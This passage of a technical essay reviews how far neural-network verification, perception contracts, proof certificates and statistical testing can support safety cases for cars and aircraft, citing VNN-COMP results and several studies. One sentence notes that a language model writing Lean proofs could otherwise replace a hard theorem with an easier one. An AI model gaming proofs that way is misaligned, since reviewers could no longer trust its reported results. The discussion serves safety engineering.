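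VNN-COMP, the annual competition that produced these results, has run since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later there were 11 teams with 13 tools, and 24 main benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Some of its results were:

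| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Proven | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

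The overall 94 per cent depends heavily on the choice of problems. Participants vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track, and the winning team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24. The tiny sentence classifiers account for almost a third of all the problems, and without them the share falls to 91 per cent. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that never splits a neuron, solved 46 per cent. However, several benchmarks leave out problems that are easy to prove, so their results are worse than they would be on a random selection.

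The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about two thousand times as many as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 problem and left more than a third of the transformer problems unsolved. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons in a fixed state. Transformers multiply intermediate values by each other, so the problem is still nonlinear even after the verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU neuron.

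### What the proof covers

A typical property for the pedestrian detector would start from one labelled image d and allow a small change ε to every pixel value:

∀x: (|xᵢ − dᵢ| ≤ ε for every i) → Cover(Enlarge(DNN(x)), label(d))

Here xᵢ and dᵢ are the i-th pixel values of the two images. The conclusion is easy to write for a verifier. If a predicted box has centre c and width w, and the post-processor enlarges it by the factor k, its left and right edges are at c − kw/2 and c + kw/2. Suppose the label runs from 0 to 60 pixels, and the verifier proves that c stays between 29 and 31 and w between 58 and 62. With k = 1.2, the left edge is then at most −3.8 and the right edge at least 63.8, so the enlarged box covers the full width of the label for every allowed change. The same calculation applies to the height. A complete proof would also have to include the step that selects a box from the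 detector's many candidates.

The closest benchmark in the competition is a reduced version of the object detector YOLOv2, with its main part replaced by a much smaller network to make verification feasible. It receives images of 52 by 52 pixels and predicts 845 boxes. Each image contains 8,112 numbers, compared with more than six million in a high-definition frame. The property requires that at least one box keep predicting the same object with sufficient confidence under any small change to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 problems. The property is weaker than requiring a box to cover the pedestrian, because it concerns only the object's class and the confidence score.

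For the set of images it covers, such a proof is far stronger than any test. If each of the 8,112 values can go up or down by one step or stay the same, there are about 10³⁸⁷⁰ possible images. The proof covers all of them, including those that an attacker might search for, whereas testing could check only a sample.

But to a human, all these images look the same. If the pedestrian takes one step, the pixels along the edge of a dark coat may change by half the brightness scale, which puts the new image far outside the set. A larger ε does not solve this. At ε = 128/255, the set around every photograph contains a uniformly grey picture, because no brightness value from 0 to 255 is more than 128 steps from 128. If two photographs show pedestrians in different places, the property would then require the detector to find a pedestrian in both places in the same grey picture. Nobody has a formula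 for the set of all images of pedestrians, and such a formula would itself be a pedestrian detector.

Making a network provably robust also tends to make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list image classifiers trained to make such proofs possible. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network classifies 84 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that 66 per cent stay correct when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design are 57 and 35 per cent. A pedestrian detector that loses accuracy on ordinary images to gain proofs about tiny changes may well be less safe than one without such proofs.

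Some benchmarks describe more realistic changes. In MetaRoom, the camera moves or turns, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 problems about recognising indoor objects. But the movements are extremely small, for example ten micrometres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second. In another benchmark, one network generates a picture of a vehicle from a requested distance and four other numbers, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture, so the verifier has only five inputs to handle. Of 21 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and refuted 12. A safety argument that uses such a proof needs the extra premise that the generated pictures are like those from a real camera.

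For the pedestrian argument, the result is a stronger premise E2. The team proves that the enlarged boxes cover the labels for each collected image and for all images within a small distance of it, rather than checking only the collected images. The generalisation premise remains, because almost every image the car will record lies outside these neighbourhoods. A theorem prover can check general theorems about how learned functions perform on new data, but their conclusions are statistical.

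Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) go further in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. They conclude that existing methods cannot achieve provable guarantees for such systems, and recommend statistical guarantees instead. One of their reasons is that verifiers can only handle problems with either few neurons or few changing inputs. They thought traditional verification was unlikely to work on networks with millions of neurons, but the VGG16 proofs suggest that they were somewhat too pessimistic about size. Their other reason, that learned components lack a specification, still holds, and faster verifiers will not change it.

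Proofs are most useful when a network has a few inputs with a physical meaning, because a formula can then describe the entire operational domain. ACAS Xu nearly meets this condition. In another benchmark, the networks certify the safety of simple control systems with two to six state variables, and the property must hold for every state within fixed limits. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 of these problems. Some tools can also verify such a network together with the vehicle or machine it controls. In a car, a small network that sets the braking force from distance and speed would be a good candidate for proof, while the network that processes camera images would be a bad one.

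### Rounding errors in the running program

The proof that y ≤ 0.5 used exact arithmetic, but a computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. The order in which a computer adds up a neuron's inputs can depend on the chip, the software library and how many images it processes at once, and on some systems it varies from run to run. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different outputs on two computers, and both may differ from the exact output.

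This is harmless for the toy network, because the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 is more than a million times larger than a typical rounding error, but it matters when the margin is tiny. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) adjusted the brightness of images to bring them close to the limit of what a verifier could prove. The verifier declared that no allowed change could alter the classification of these images, yet they found allowed changes that did when the network ran on PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations for unaltered test images.

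In 2021, Dániel Zombori and others showed that rounding inside the verifier can also cause false proofs in tools that use a numerical optimiser for part of the work. Tools that rely on carefully rounded bounds do not have this weakness, but their proofs still apply to the network as computed in exact arithmetic, not to the one that runs.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested whether this difference can hide serious faults. They altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that it behaved differently on different computers. One version was correct on 98.11 per cent of test images at one numerical precision and on 0.11 per cent at another. They tried eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration falsely declared at least two of the altered networks robust. They knew of no verifier that was reliable for networks as they actually run.

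These networks were sabotaged, and the study gives no reason to expect such extreme behaviour from a network trained in good faith. Sabotage is a concern for a manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier it does not trust. For a manufacturer's own network, the more realistic problem is a property that holds in exact arithmetic by a very small margin.

A safety argument can deal with that problem by adding the premise that, for every input in the set, the running program's output differs from the exact output by at most δ. The verifier then has to prove a slightly stronger property. In the toy example with δ = 0.01, proving that y ≤ 0.59 in exact arithmetic guarantees that the computed y is at most 0.6. For a pedestrian box, δ would be a distance in pixels.

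The new premise also needs support. For a plain sum of n numbers in single precision, a textbook result limits the error to roughly (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order of addition. This limit is usually far larger than the actual error, and the gap grows over many layers. The limit also does not apply directly to faster methods that do more than reorder the sum. Szász and colleagues expect that reliable verifiers will have to make strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed precision and a fixed order of operations. Another option is to run the network in integer or fixed-point arithmetic, which makes rounding errors easier to bound. This may suit cars, where the manufacturer controls the hardware.

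The competition's organisers face the same difficulty when they judge counterexamples. Since 2026, they fully accept a counterexample only if it violates the property with no numerical tolerance when they run the network on one fixed software version. If it misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool that claims a proof, so two verifiers can give opposite answers to the same problem and both receive full points.

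### Certificates that a small program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, and verifiers make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955. Agate's developer attributes its total partly to a late programming error in how the tool wrote out counterexamples.

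False proofs are the dangerous kind of verifier error, and they can go unnoticed. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed almost all problems with known counterexamples, and warn that the benchmark may not expose unreliable verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs could be a real advance or an error, and the competition has no way to determine which.

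A *certificate*, which records the proof in enough detail for a proof checker, would settle the matter. For the toy network, the certificate contains the split on h2 and, for each case, a list of facts to add up:

| Case | Facts | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| h2 inactive | y − h1 + h2 = 0; h1 − x = 0; −h2 = 0; x ≤ 0.5 | y ≤ 0.5 |
| h2 active | y − h1 + h2 = 0; h1 − x = 0; x − h2 = 0.5 | y = 0.5 |

A checker confirms that the two cases cover all possibilities, that each fact follows from the network or the case, and that the sums are correct. Both sums contradict y > 0.6, so no counterexample exists. In larger problems, the certificate also gives a multiplier to apply to each fact before adding. Finding the right split into cases and the right multipliers can take hours, but checking them only requires ordinary arithmetic. However, a certificate must cover every case the verifier examined, so it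 can become very long.

In 2022, Omri Isac and others extended Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to produce certificates of this kind. The first checker was a conventional C++ program, so users had to trust that its code was correct and that its own rounding errors did not affect the result. Remi Desmartin and others later wrote a checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Their checker calculates with exact fractions, and they used Imandra to prove that whenever it accepts a certificate, the property is true. Users no longer have to trust Marabou or the C++ code, but they still have to trust Imandra and make sure that the certificate describes the right network and property.

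Exact checking would catch the errors that Zombori and others provoked inside verifiers. It does not help with the errors that Szász and colleagues exploited, because the certificate also covers only the network as computed in exact arithmetic. If a car runs the network in single precision, its safety argument still needs the premise about δ.

Certificates are not yet routine. The 2026 competition did not require them for any of the winner's 1,982 proofs, and Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal. It would be particularly useful for tools such as Vibecheck, which its two developers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 problems solved and no incorrect answers. This record is encouraging, but a team that relies on one of Vibecheck's proofs in a safety case would have better reason to trust it if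 a small verified program had checked it.

### Proving something about the right network

Developers usually train a network in one program, export it to a file, and give that file to the verifier. The car may run another version. If the verifier assumes pixel values between 0 and 1 but the car's software supplies values between 0 and 255, the proof is correct but doesn't cover the inputs the network receives in the car. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists other causes of such mismatches, including different conventions for padding the edges of an image and for ordering the numbers in memory.

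TorchLean addresses this by defining the network inside the theorem prover Lean. Developers write the definition in a style similar to PyTorch and use it for training, running and proving. Lean can interpret it with exact numbers for proofs, 32-bit numbers for execution, or ranges for bounds. For the toy network, one definition of y would produce both the bound y ≤ 1 and the value that a computer calculates for x = 0.7, including its rounding error. TorchLean can also use results from outside verifiers such as α,β-CROWN as certificates, which Lean checks against its own definition of the network.

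The proofs don't cover the fast GPU routines, which George and colleagues describe as interfaces to external software rather than verified code. If a car runs the network on a GPU, the team has to trust or test that these routines compute what the Lean definition specifies. The same applies to the chip and to the software that prepares the camera image, unless the definition includes that preparation. George and colleagues tried the system on selected problems in the competition's format, which shows that the approach can work but not that it can match the fastest verifiers on large networks.

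### What aviation authorities accept

Authorities already accept formal proofs as evidence for conventional aircraft software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the DO-178C guidelines, allows an applicant to replace some tests with formal analysis. The method must never classify a property as true when it might be false, and the applicant must justify every assumption behind the analysis. If the analysis covers the source code, the applicant must also show that the result holds for the compiled program. Some tests on the actual computer are still required.

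It would be difficult for a network proof to meet these conditions today. The false proofs described above conflict with the first condition, and the differences between exact and computed outputs make it hard to transfer a result to the compiled program. A larger obstacle would remain even with a perfect verifier, because DO-178C calls for engineers to trace code back to requirements, and nobody can name the requirement that a single learned weight fulfils. DO-333 does not solve this, since it was not written with machine learning in mind.

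The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing separate guidance for learned components. The second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, treats formal methods as one possible way to show that a trained model is stable and robust. They would supplement, but not replace, a wider set of evidence about requirements, data, training and testing. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications. An applicant who wants credit for a network proof therefore has to agree with the authority on how much the proof counts as evidence.

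EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace examined the use of formal methods for this purpose in a joint report in April 2023. Collins has also contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. The estimate helps to schedule maintenance and could also inform pilots during a flight. Some properties require the estimate to stay nearly constant when 2 to 16 sensor readings change by 5 to 40 per cent. Others require it to move in the right direction as readings change, or to fall within an expected range under given conditions. An engineer can justify each of these from knowledge of the component, without having to define anything as hard to define as a pedestrian. In 2026, seven verifiers solved all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17.

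## From a guarantee about the component to a claim about the system

A safety case must support a claim about the whole car, for example that it stops before hitting a pedestrian standing in its lane. A guarantee about the detector is only one premise of that claim. Engineers connect the two by *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each component has a contract of assumptions and guarantees, like the one Burton and Herd write for a machine-learning function. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) explain in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* that a team can then develop and assure each component separately. Engineers must also show that every assumption follows from another component's guarantees or from what the environment provides.

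### A contract for braking

Suppose a car approaches a stationary pedestrian at 30 km/h. By Feifel and colleagues' calculation, it needs 22 metres to stop. The two contracts are:

- Perception: the measured distance m differs from the true distance t by at most e = 1.5 metres.
- Braking: once the program decides to brake, the car stops within d = 22 metres.

If the program brakes while m is at least d + e = 23.5 metres, then t is at least m − e, which is at least d, and the car stops in time.

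At ten camera images per second, the car travels 0.83 metres between images, so the program cannot rely on getting a reading of exactly 23.5 metres. It should therefore brake at the first reading of 24.4 metres or less, which is d + e + 0.83, rounded up. The previous reading was above 24.4 metres, so the true distance was then above 22.9 metres. The car has since travelled 0.83 metres, so more than 22 metres remain.

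This proof assumes that there was an earlier reading. If the detector first reports the pedestrian at 10 metres, the car brakes too late, however accurate the reading is. The perception contract therefore also has to require the detector to report every pedestrian before the true distance falls below 22 metres, and in every image from then on. The team can relax the contract to allow four missed images in a row, but the program then has to brake at 27.7 metres.

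The proof uses only the upper half of the error bound, m ≤ t + e. A reading that is too short makes the car brake early, which is safe for the pedestrian. But, as with containment, a useless detector can satisfy this upper bound, so the detector also needs a limit on false alarms and short readings.

Suppose the team later installs a detector that guarantees an error of at most 2 metres. That guarantee no longer implies the 1.5-metre bound that the program assumes. The team has to raise the threshold by half a metre or improve the detector, but the argument about the brakes does not change. McGeorge and Glomsrud give each such link its own module in the safety case, so that when one component changes, reviewers do not have to reread the arguments for all the others.

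### The controller's side

Steering is harder to analyse than braking because every estimate affects where the car goes next. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, proved that a car steered by a small neural network never leaves a safe region around a straight path. They used a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the car's position and heading that meets three conditions:

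- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B equals 0, the car's motion makes it fall.

To become unsafe, the car would have to cross from B = 0 to a positive value, which the third condition rules out. The method worked for networks with a thousand neurons, but they received the car's exact distance and angle from the path. If a camera estimates these values instead, the third condition has to hold for every estimate that the perception contract permits.

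The argument uses induction over time to avoid circularity. Perception may be accurate only while the car is near the middle of the lane, and keeping the car there depends on accurate perception. The car starts in the region where perception is accurate, so the first estimate is good enough to keep it in that region for the next step. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, put this into a definition. A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates, and it has to satisfy two conditions:

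- Conformance: for every state x in the region and every environment, such as a given light and weather, the estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the system stays safe if perception returns any value in M(x) at each step.

A solver can often prove correctness, because it concerns only numbers and equations of motion.

### Why conformance resists proof

For the braking example, conformance would read

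∀s, t: Pedestrian(s, t) → |DNN(Camera(s)) − t| ≤ e

where s is a street scene, Pedestrian(s, t) means that a pedestrian stands t metres ahead in it, and DNN now stands for everything that turns an image into a distance. A prover needs definitions of both Camera and Pedestrian. Camera would have to state which pixels result from every possible street in every light. Pedestrian would have to settle whether a child in a pushchair counts, or someone lying on the road, or a mannequin that a shopkeeper is carrying across it. People decide such cases easily, but nobody has written down a rule in terms of shapes and materials that decides them all.

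*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh et al., 2023) concludes that conformance cannot be formally proved, because there is no formal specification of which images belong to which true state. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji et al., 2025) identifies two obstacles, the way an image arises from a scene and the lack of meaningful specifications for neural networks. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li et al.) predicts that fully formal verification of perception will remain difficult for the foreseeable future.

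A contract does not define "pedestrian", but it confines the problem of the missing definition to testing. The proof about braking refers to m and t, not to what a pedestrian looks like. To compare m with t, testers need the true value in each test rather than a general definition. A surveyor can supply that value for an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a runway, whereas tests involving pedestrians first require someone to decide who counts as one.

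Researchers have tried three substitutes for a proof of conformance, and each leaves a different premise to be supported by data:

| Substitute | What the analysis covers | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A contract learned from images | Every estimate that the contract permits | New images lead to permitted estimates. |
| An image generator in place of the camera | Every image the generator can produce | The network treats real images like generated ones. |
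| Error rates in place of a bound | The probability of failure at those rates | The rates hold in operation and depend only on the true state. |

### Contracts learned from images

Astorga and colleagues studied a robot that drives between rows of corn and a lane-keeping system for a small electric vehicle. For the lane-keeping system, they collected 24,144 simulated road images, each with the vehicle's true position and heading and the network's estimate of both. For each image, a solver determined whether the vehicle would still satisfy a condition that keeps it in its lane if it acted on the estimate.

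A learning program then proposed a contract that permits all the harmless estimates, and the solver searched for a permitted estimate that would break the condition. The solver returned each one to the learner as a counterexample until it found no more. The resulting contracts can allow larger errors in the middle of the lane than at its edge, which a single bound e cannot do.

The team divided the vehicle's positions and headings into 40 regions. In the most successful set-up, the program found a contract for all 40. Every training image led to safe steering in 30 regions, but in the other ten, the network's estimates for some training images broke the contract's condition. A contract for one of these ten regions requires better perception than the present network provides.

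On images from 800 further simulated drives, contracts of this type classified 99.89 per cent of the estimates correctly in safe regions and 88.57 per cent in other regions. These percentages measure how well a contract separates harmless from harmful errors, not how often perception conforms to it. The correctness guarantee also has a small gap, because the team accepted a contract as safe when the solver returned only false counterexamples, while acknowledging that this is not a proof.

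In their 2023 paper on aircraft landing and drone racing, Li and colleagues do estimate how often perception conforms. For a fixed contract and n random samples, Hoeffding's inequality states that with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where p̂ is the measured rate. To be 99.9 per cent confident that p is no more than one percentage point below p̂, a team needs about 34,500 samples. It should also use fresh ones, because the inequality doesn't apply to samples that shaped the contract, and the published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples it counts.

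The correctness proof assumes that *every* estimate conforms, so even a high conformance rate does not satisfy it. If 99 per cent conform and the system makes ten estimates per second, it will average six violations a minute, and the proof does not cover what happens after any of them.

Li and colleagues also use failed proof attempts to narrow the claim. When they cannot prove a contract correct, their algorithm removes difficult conditions, such as a low sun, and tries again until it finds a proof or a counterexample. The excluded conditions become limits on the operational domain, which someone has to enforce. The more recent *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still needs data because it also relies on empirical validation of conformance.

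### A generator in place of the camera

In the TaxiNet example, which several groups have studied, a neural network uses images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's sideways offset p from the runway centre line and its heading error θ. A simple rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ to keep the aircraft on the runway.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to generate the images the camera would capture. Its inputs are p, θ and two numbers for other variation, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. It outputs a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, the size the steering network requires. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, few enough for a network verifier.

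Katz and colleagues divided the offsets and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier calculated the range of steering angles over all the pictures the generator could produce there. They used this range to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, up to 10 metres from the centre line, stays on the runway if its heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft gets near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

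These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. It was trained on 10,000 images of one 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. To test the generator, they measured how far each training image is from the nearest image it can produce. Small distances are encouraging, but the network's output could still differ between the two images. A verifier could address this by also covering every image within that distance of a generated one, but the proof would be harder.

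The choice of generator also determines what the proof covers. Katz and colleagues found that their generator often produced flawed pictures when its two extra inputs were near their limits of −1 and 1, so they restricted both to between −0.8 and 0.8. By their measure the generator hardly got worse, but the proof now covers fewer pictures.

Scaling the method to street scenes would be hard. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the original colour images were 200 by 360 pixels, and that Katz and colleagues also replaced their first generator with a smaller one to make verification feasible. Reducing the image height by the same factor would shrink a pedestrian from 190 pixels tall to fewer than eight.

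### Error rates in place of a bound

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They divided TaxiNet's offsets and headings into a few classes and ran the network on 11,108 test samples. For each true class, they counted how often the network reported each possible class, and turned the counts into probabilities. A program can combine such a table with a model of the aircraft's movement to calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the runway. The method needs no access to the network's internals, so the network's size does not matter.

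Like the failure rate in the night-image example, the table depends on the mix of test conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives parts of two tables for TaxiNet, one for bright light and one for dark. When only the four states shown are counted, the network recognised the state coded (0,0) in 91 per cent of cases in bright light (964 of 1,056) but 44 per cent in the dark (499 of 1,147). For the state coded (1,0), the share fell from 85 to 11 per cent.

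The calculation also assumes that each error depends only on the current true state, not on earlier errors. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of images. If the misses are independent, it misses the pedestrian in three consecutive images once in a thousand times. If it misses certain pedestrians because of their dark coats, it will probably miss them in all three images, and the chance of three consecutive misses may be close to one in ten.

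### Proofs, tests and assumptions in one calculation

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines different kinds of evidence into one guarantee. The user describes a system as components with contracts, and supports each contract with a proof, a set of simulated runs, or an assumption with a stated probability and confidence.

The main example is a car that brakes automatically behind another car. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and a filter passes on the median of the three readings. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate to 10 centimetres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and that the laser is equally accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the radar and laser readings are within 10 centimetres of the truth. The median equals one of these two readings or lies between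 them, so it is also within 10 centimetres of the truth, whatever the camera reports.

The case rests on the following evidence:

| Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The radar and laser are accurate under their stated conditions. | Assumption |
| The filter returns the median. | Lean proof |
| The filtered distance is accurate in all other conditions. | Simulated runs |
| The speedometer is accurate. | Assumption |
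| The program brakes fully if the measured distance is too short. | Lean proof |
| Full braking slows the car by a stated amount. | Assumption: at least 99%, with 99.9% confidence |
| Together, these contracts keep the cars more than 5 metres apart. | Lean proof |

The sensor guarantees cover 35 per cent of the simulated situations, so the tool can spend its whole testing budget on the other 65 per cent. After eight hours, it concluded that perception meets its contract in at least 95.59 per cent of runs. Braking may fail in a further 1 per cent. In the worst case the two kinds of failure never coincide, so the tool adds them:

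4.41% + 1% = 5.41%

The resulting guarantee for the whole system is 94.59 per cent. Each part has a confidence of 99.9 per cent, and the tool multiplies these to get an overall confidence of 99.8 per cent, which assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Without the sensor guarantees, eight hours of simulation supported a guarantee of only 91.55 per cent.

Lean checks the logic of the program and of the combination. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements from the contracts, and the user supplies proofs for Lean to check. A separate tool, Pacti, calculates many of the simpler combinations automatically. None of this shows that a real radar meets its specification or that the simulator resembles a road, which Vin and colleagues leave to future work. The simulated camera is also much simpler than a real one. It returns the true distance plus a little random noise, so no neural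 network processes an image.

The printed results also contain a discrepancy. The tool found violations in 220 of 3,594 valid runs (6.1 per cent) when it tested perception in all conditions, and in 197 of 3,643 (5.4 per cent) when it tested only the difficult conditions. If perception never fails in the easy conditions, as the sensor guarantees imply, the rate over all conditions should be about 3.6 per cent. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The simulated sensors may sometimes break their assumed guarantees, or the two test runs may have differed in some other way. If the 6.1 per cent figure is right, the bound of 95.59 per cent is false, even though Lean accepted every proof. A few hundred simulated runs in the easy conditions would probably show which explanation is correct.

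A second example is a drone that flies along a wall in wind. The assumed sensor and flight conditions cover 53 per cent of situations, and the guarantee after eight hours is 99.81 per cent, compared with 99.61 per cent from testing alone. Claude Code wrote the Lean proofs in a few minutes, whereas the handwritten proofs for the braking example took significant time. ScenicProver generates the theorem statements, so a language model cannot replace a hard theorem with an easier one.

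### A public safety case for pedestrian braking

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians with a neural network from the YOLO family and runs only in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the system and its complete safety case under an open-source licence. They followed AMLAS, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence, and found that the safety case was large even though they had deliberately kept the operational domain minimal.

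The argument starts from safety requirements on the whole system. The team derived the detector's requirements from these, considering the software architecture and the operational domain. AMLAS then calls for tests of the detector on images that had no influence on training, followed by tests of the complete system. The system tests matter because, as Borg and colleagues note, many safety violations can't be seen by looking at the detector alone.

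In the braking example, the detector's measurable requirements can be calculated from the speed, the stopping distance and the threshold. The detector must report the pedestrian by 22 metres, overestimate the distance by no more than 1.5 metres, and miss no more than four images in a row. Arithmetic cannot determine how many successful tests would justify a claim about "every pedestrian", or how many false alarms drivers will accept.

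Several steps in SMIRK's safety case depend on this kind of judgement. The team needed a formula to score the trained networks and choose among them, and Borg and colleagues warn that this formula contains essential trade-offs that the whole team has to agree on. One network may miss fewer pedestrians while another causes less unnecessary braking, and the weights in the formula determine which one goes into the car. The team also found evaluating object detectors so unintuitive that it recommends internal training on it.

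The simulated images are another weakness in the argument, particularly the ones without pedestrians. A simulator contains only the objects that someone has modelled, while real streets also have statues, film posters and coats on hangers outside shops. A low rate of false alarms in the simulator is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on real streets. SMIRK includes a check meant to reject inputs that differ too much from the training data, but its developers also have to choose the threshold.

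Borg and colleagues claim their evidence is sufficient for the detector in SMIRK. They also cite Willers and others, who consider it an open question how to tell whether a safety case covers a given concern well enough. The code and safety case are public, so anyone who disagrees with a judgement can change it, for example by giving missed pedestrians more weight in the scoring formula, and see which network the team would then have chosen.

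## Statistical evidence where no proof is possible

No number of successful tests can prove that a detector will detect every pedestrian in the operational domain, because the next image may be the first failure. Tests can support the weaker claim that, with confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability is at most ε. Here δ limits the probability that a detector with a failure probability above ε would pass the tests by luck.

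### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the detector fails on a random input with probability p, and the team tests it on n inputs, each an independent random draw from operation. It passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is greater than ε, this probability is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. The team therefore needs enough tests to make (1 − ε)ⁿ no larger than δ, which means

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε

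For 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the team needs about 3/ε tests without a failure. That is 29,956 tests for ε = 10⁻⁴ and about 3 billion for ε = 10⁻⁹.

The 95 per cent confidence level is a property of the test and is not the probability that the claim is true for a particular detector. That probability also depends on how plausible the claim was before the tests. If a supplier submits 100 detectors that all fail more often than ε, up to five can be expected to pass, even though the claim is false for all of them.

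If the team plans in advance to allow one failure, it needs about 47,400 tests for ε = 10⁻⁴ instead of 29,956. If it repairs the detector after a failure, it has a new detector, and the count restarts from zero.

The tests must also be independent. At ten images per second, 10,000 consecutive images cover 17 minutes of driving and perhaps a few dozen pedestrians. A detector that finds a pedestrian in one image will probably find the same person in the next, so these images contain far less information than 10,000 separate encounters. Counting encounters is safer, and ε is then the failure probability per encounter.

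### Why testing cannot reach very low failure probabilities

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how a failure probability per input adds up over a flight. A program that processes K inputs per hour, and fails on each with probability p, fails at least once in t hours with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ

A detector with p = 10⁻⁴ that processes ten images per second has a 97 per cent chance of at least one failure in an hour if the failures are independent. A claim that required 30,000 successful tests therefore offers little assurance about a single drive.

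Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, considered a requirement that the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most 10⁻⁹. At ten inputs per second, the probability p of failure on each input can then be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that only just meets this requirement would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought more than ten copies would rarely be affordable.

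They also examined the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate. For one program, the trend reached the required level only after 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs rarely. If a system receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take 1.32 years. A flight controller, however, receives ten or more inputs per second.

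A requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

They analyse failure-free operation with Bayesian statistics, which combines a prior belief with the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours with probability

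t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 without failure and a 0.1 per cent chance of running another million. An observer with a strong prior belief can claim more, but then most of the confidence comes from the belief. In one example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median of a million hours to the next failure essentially has to believe that figure before testing.

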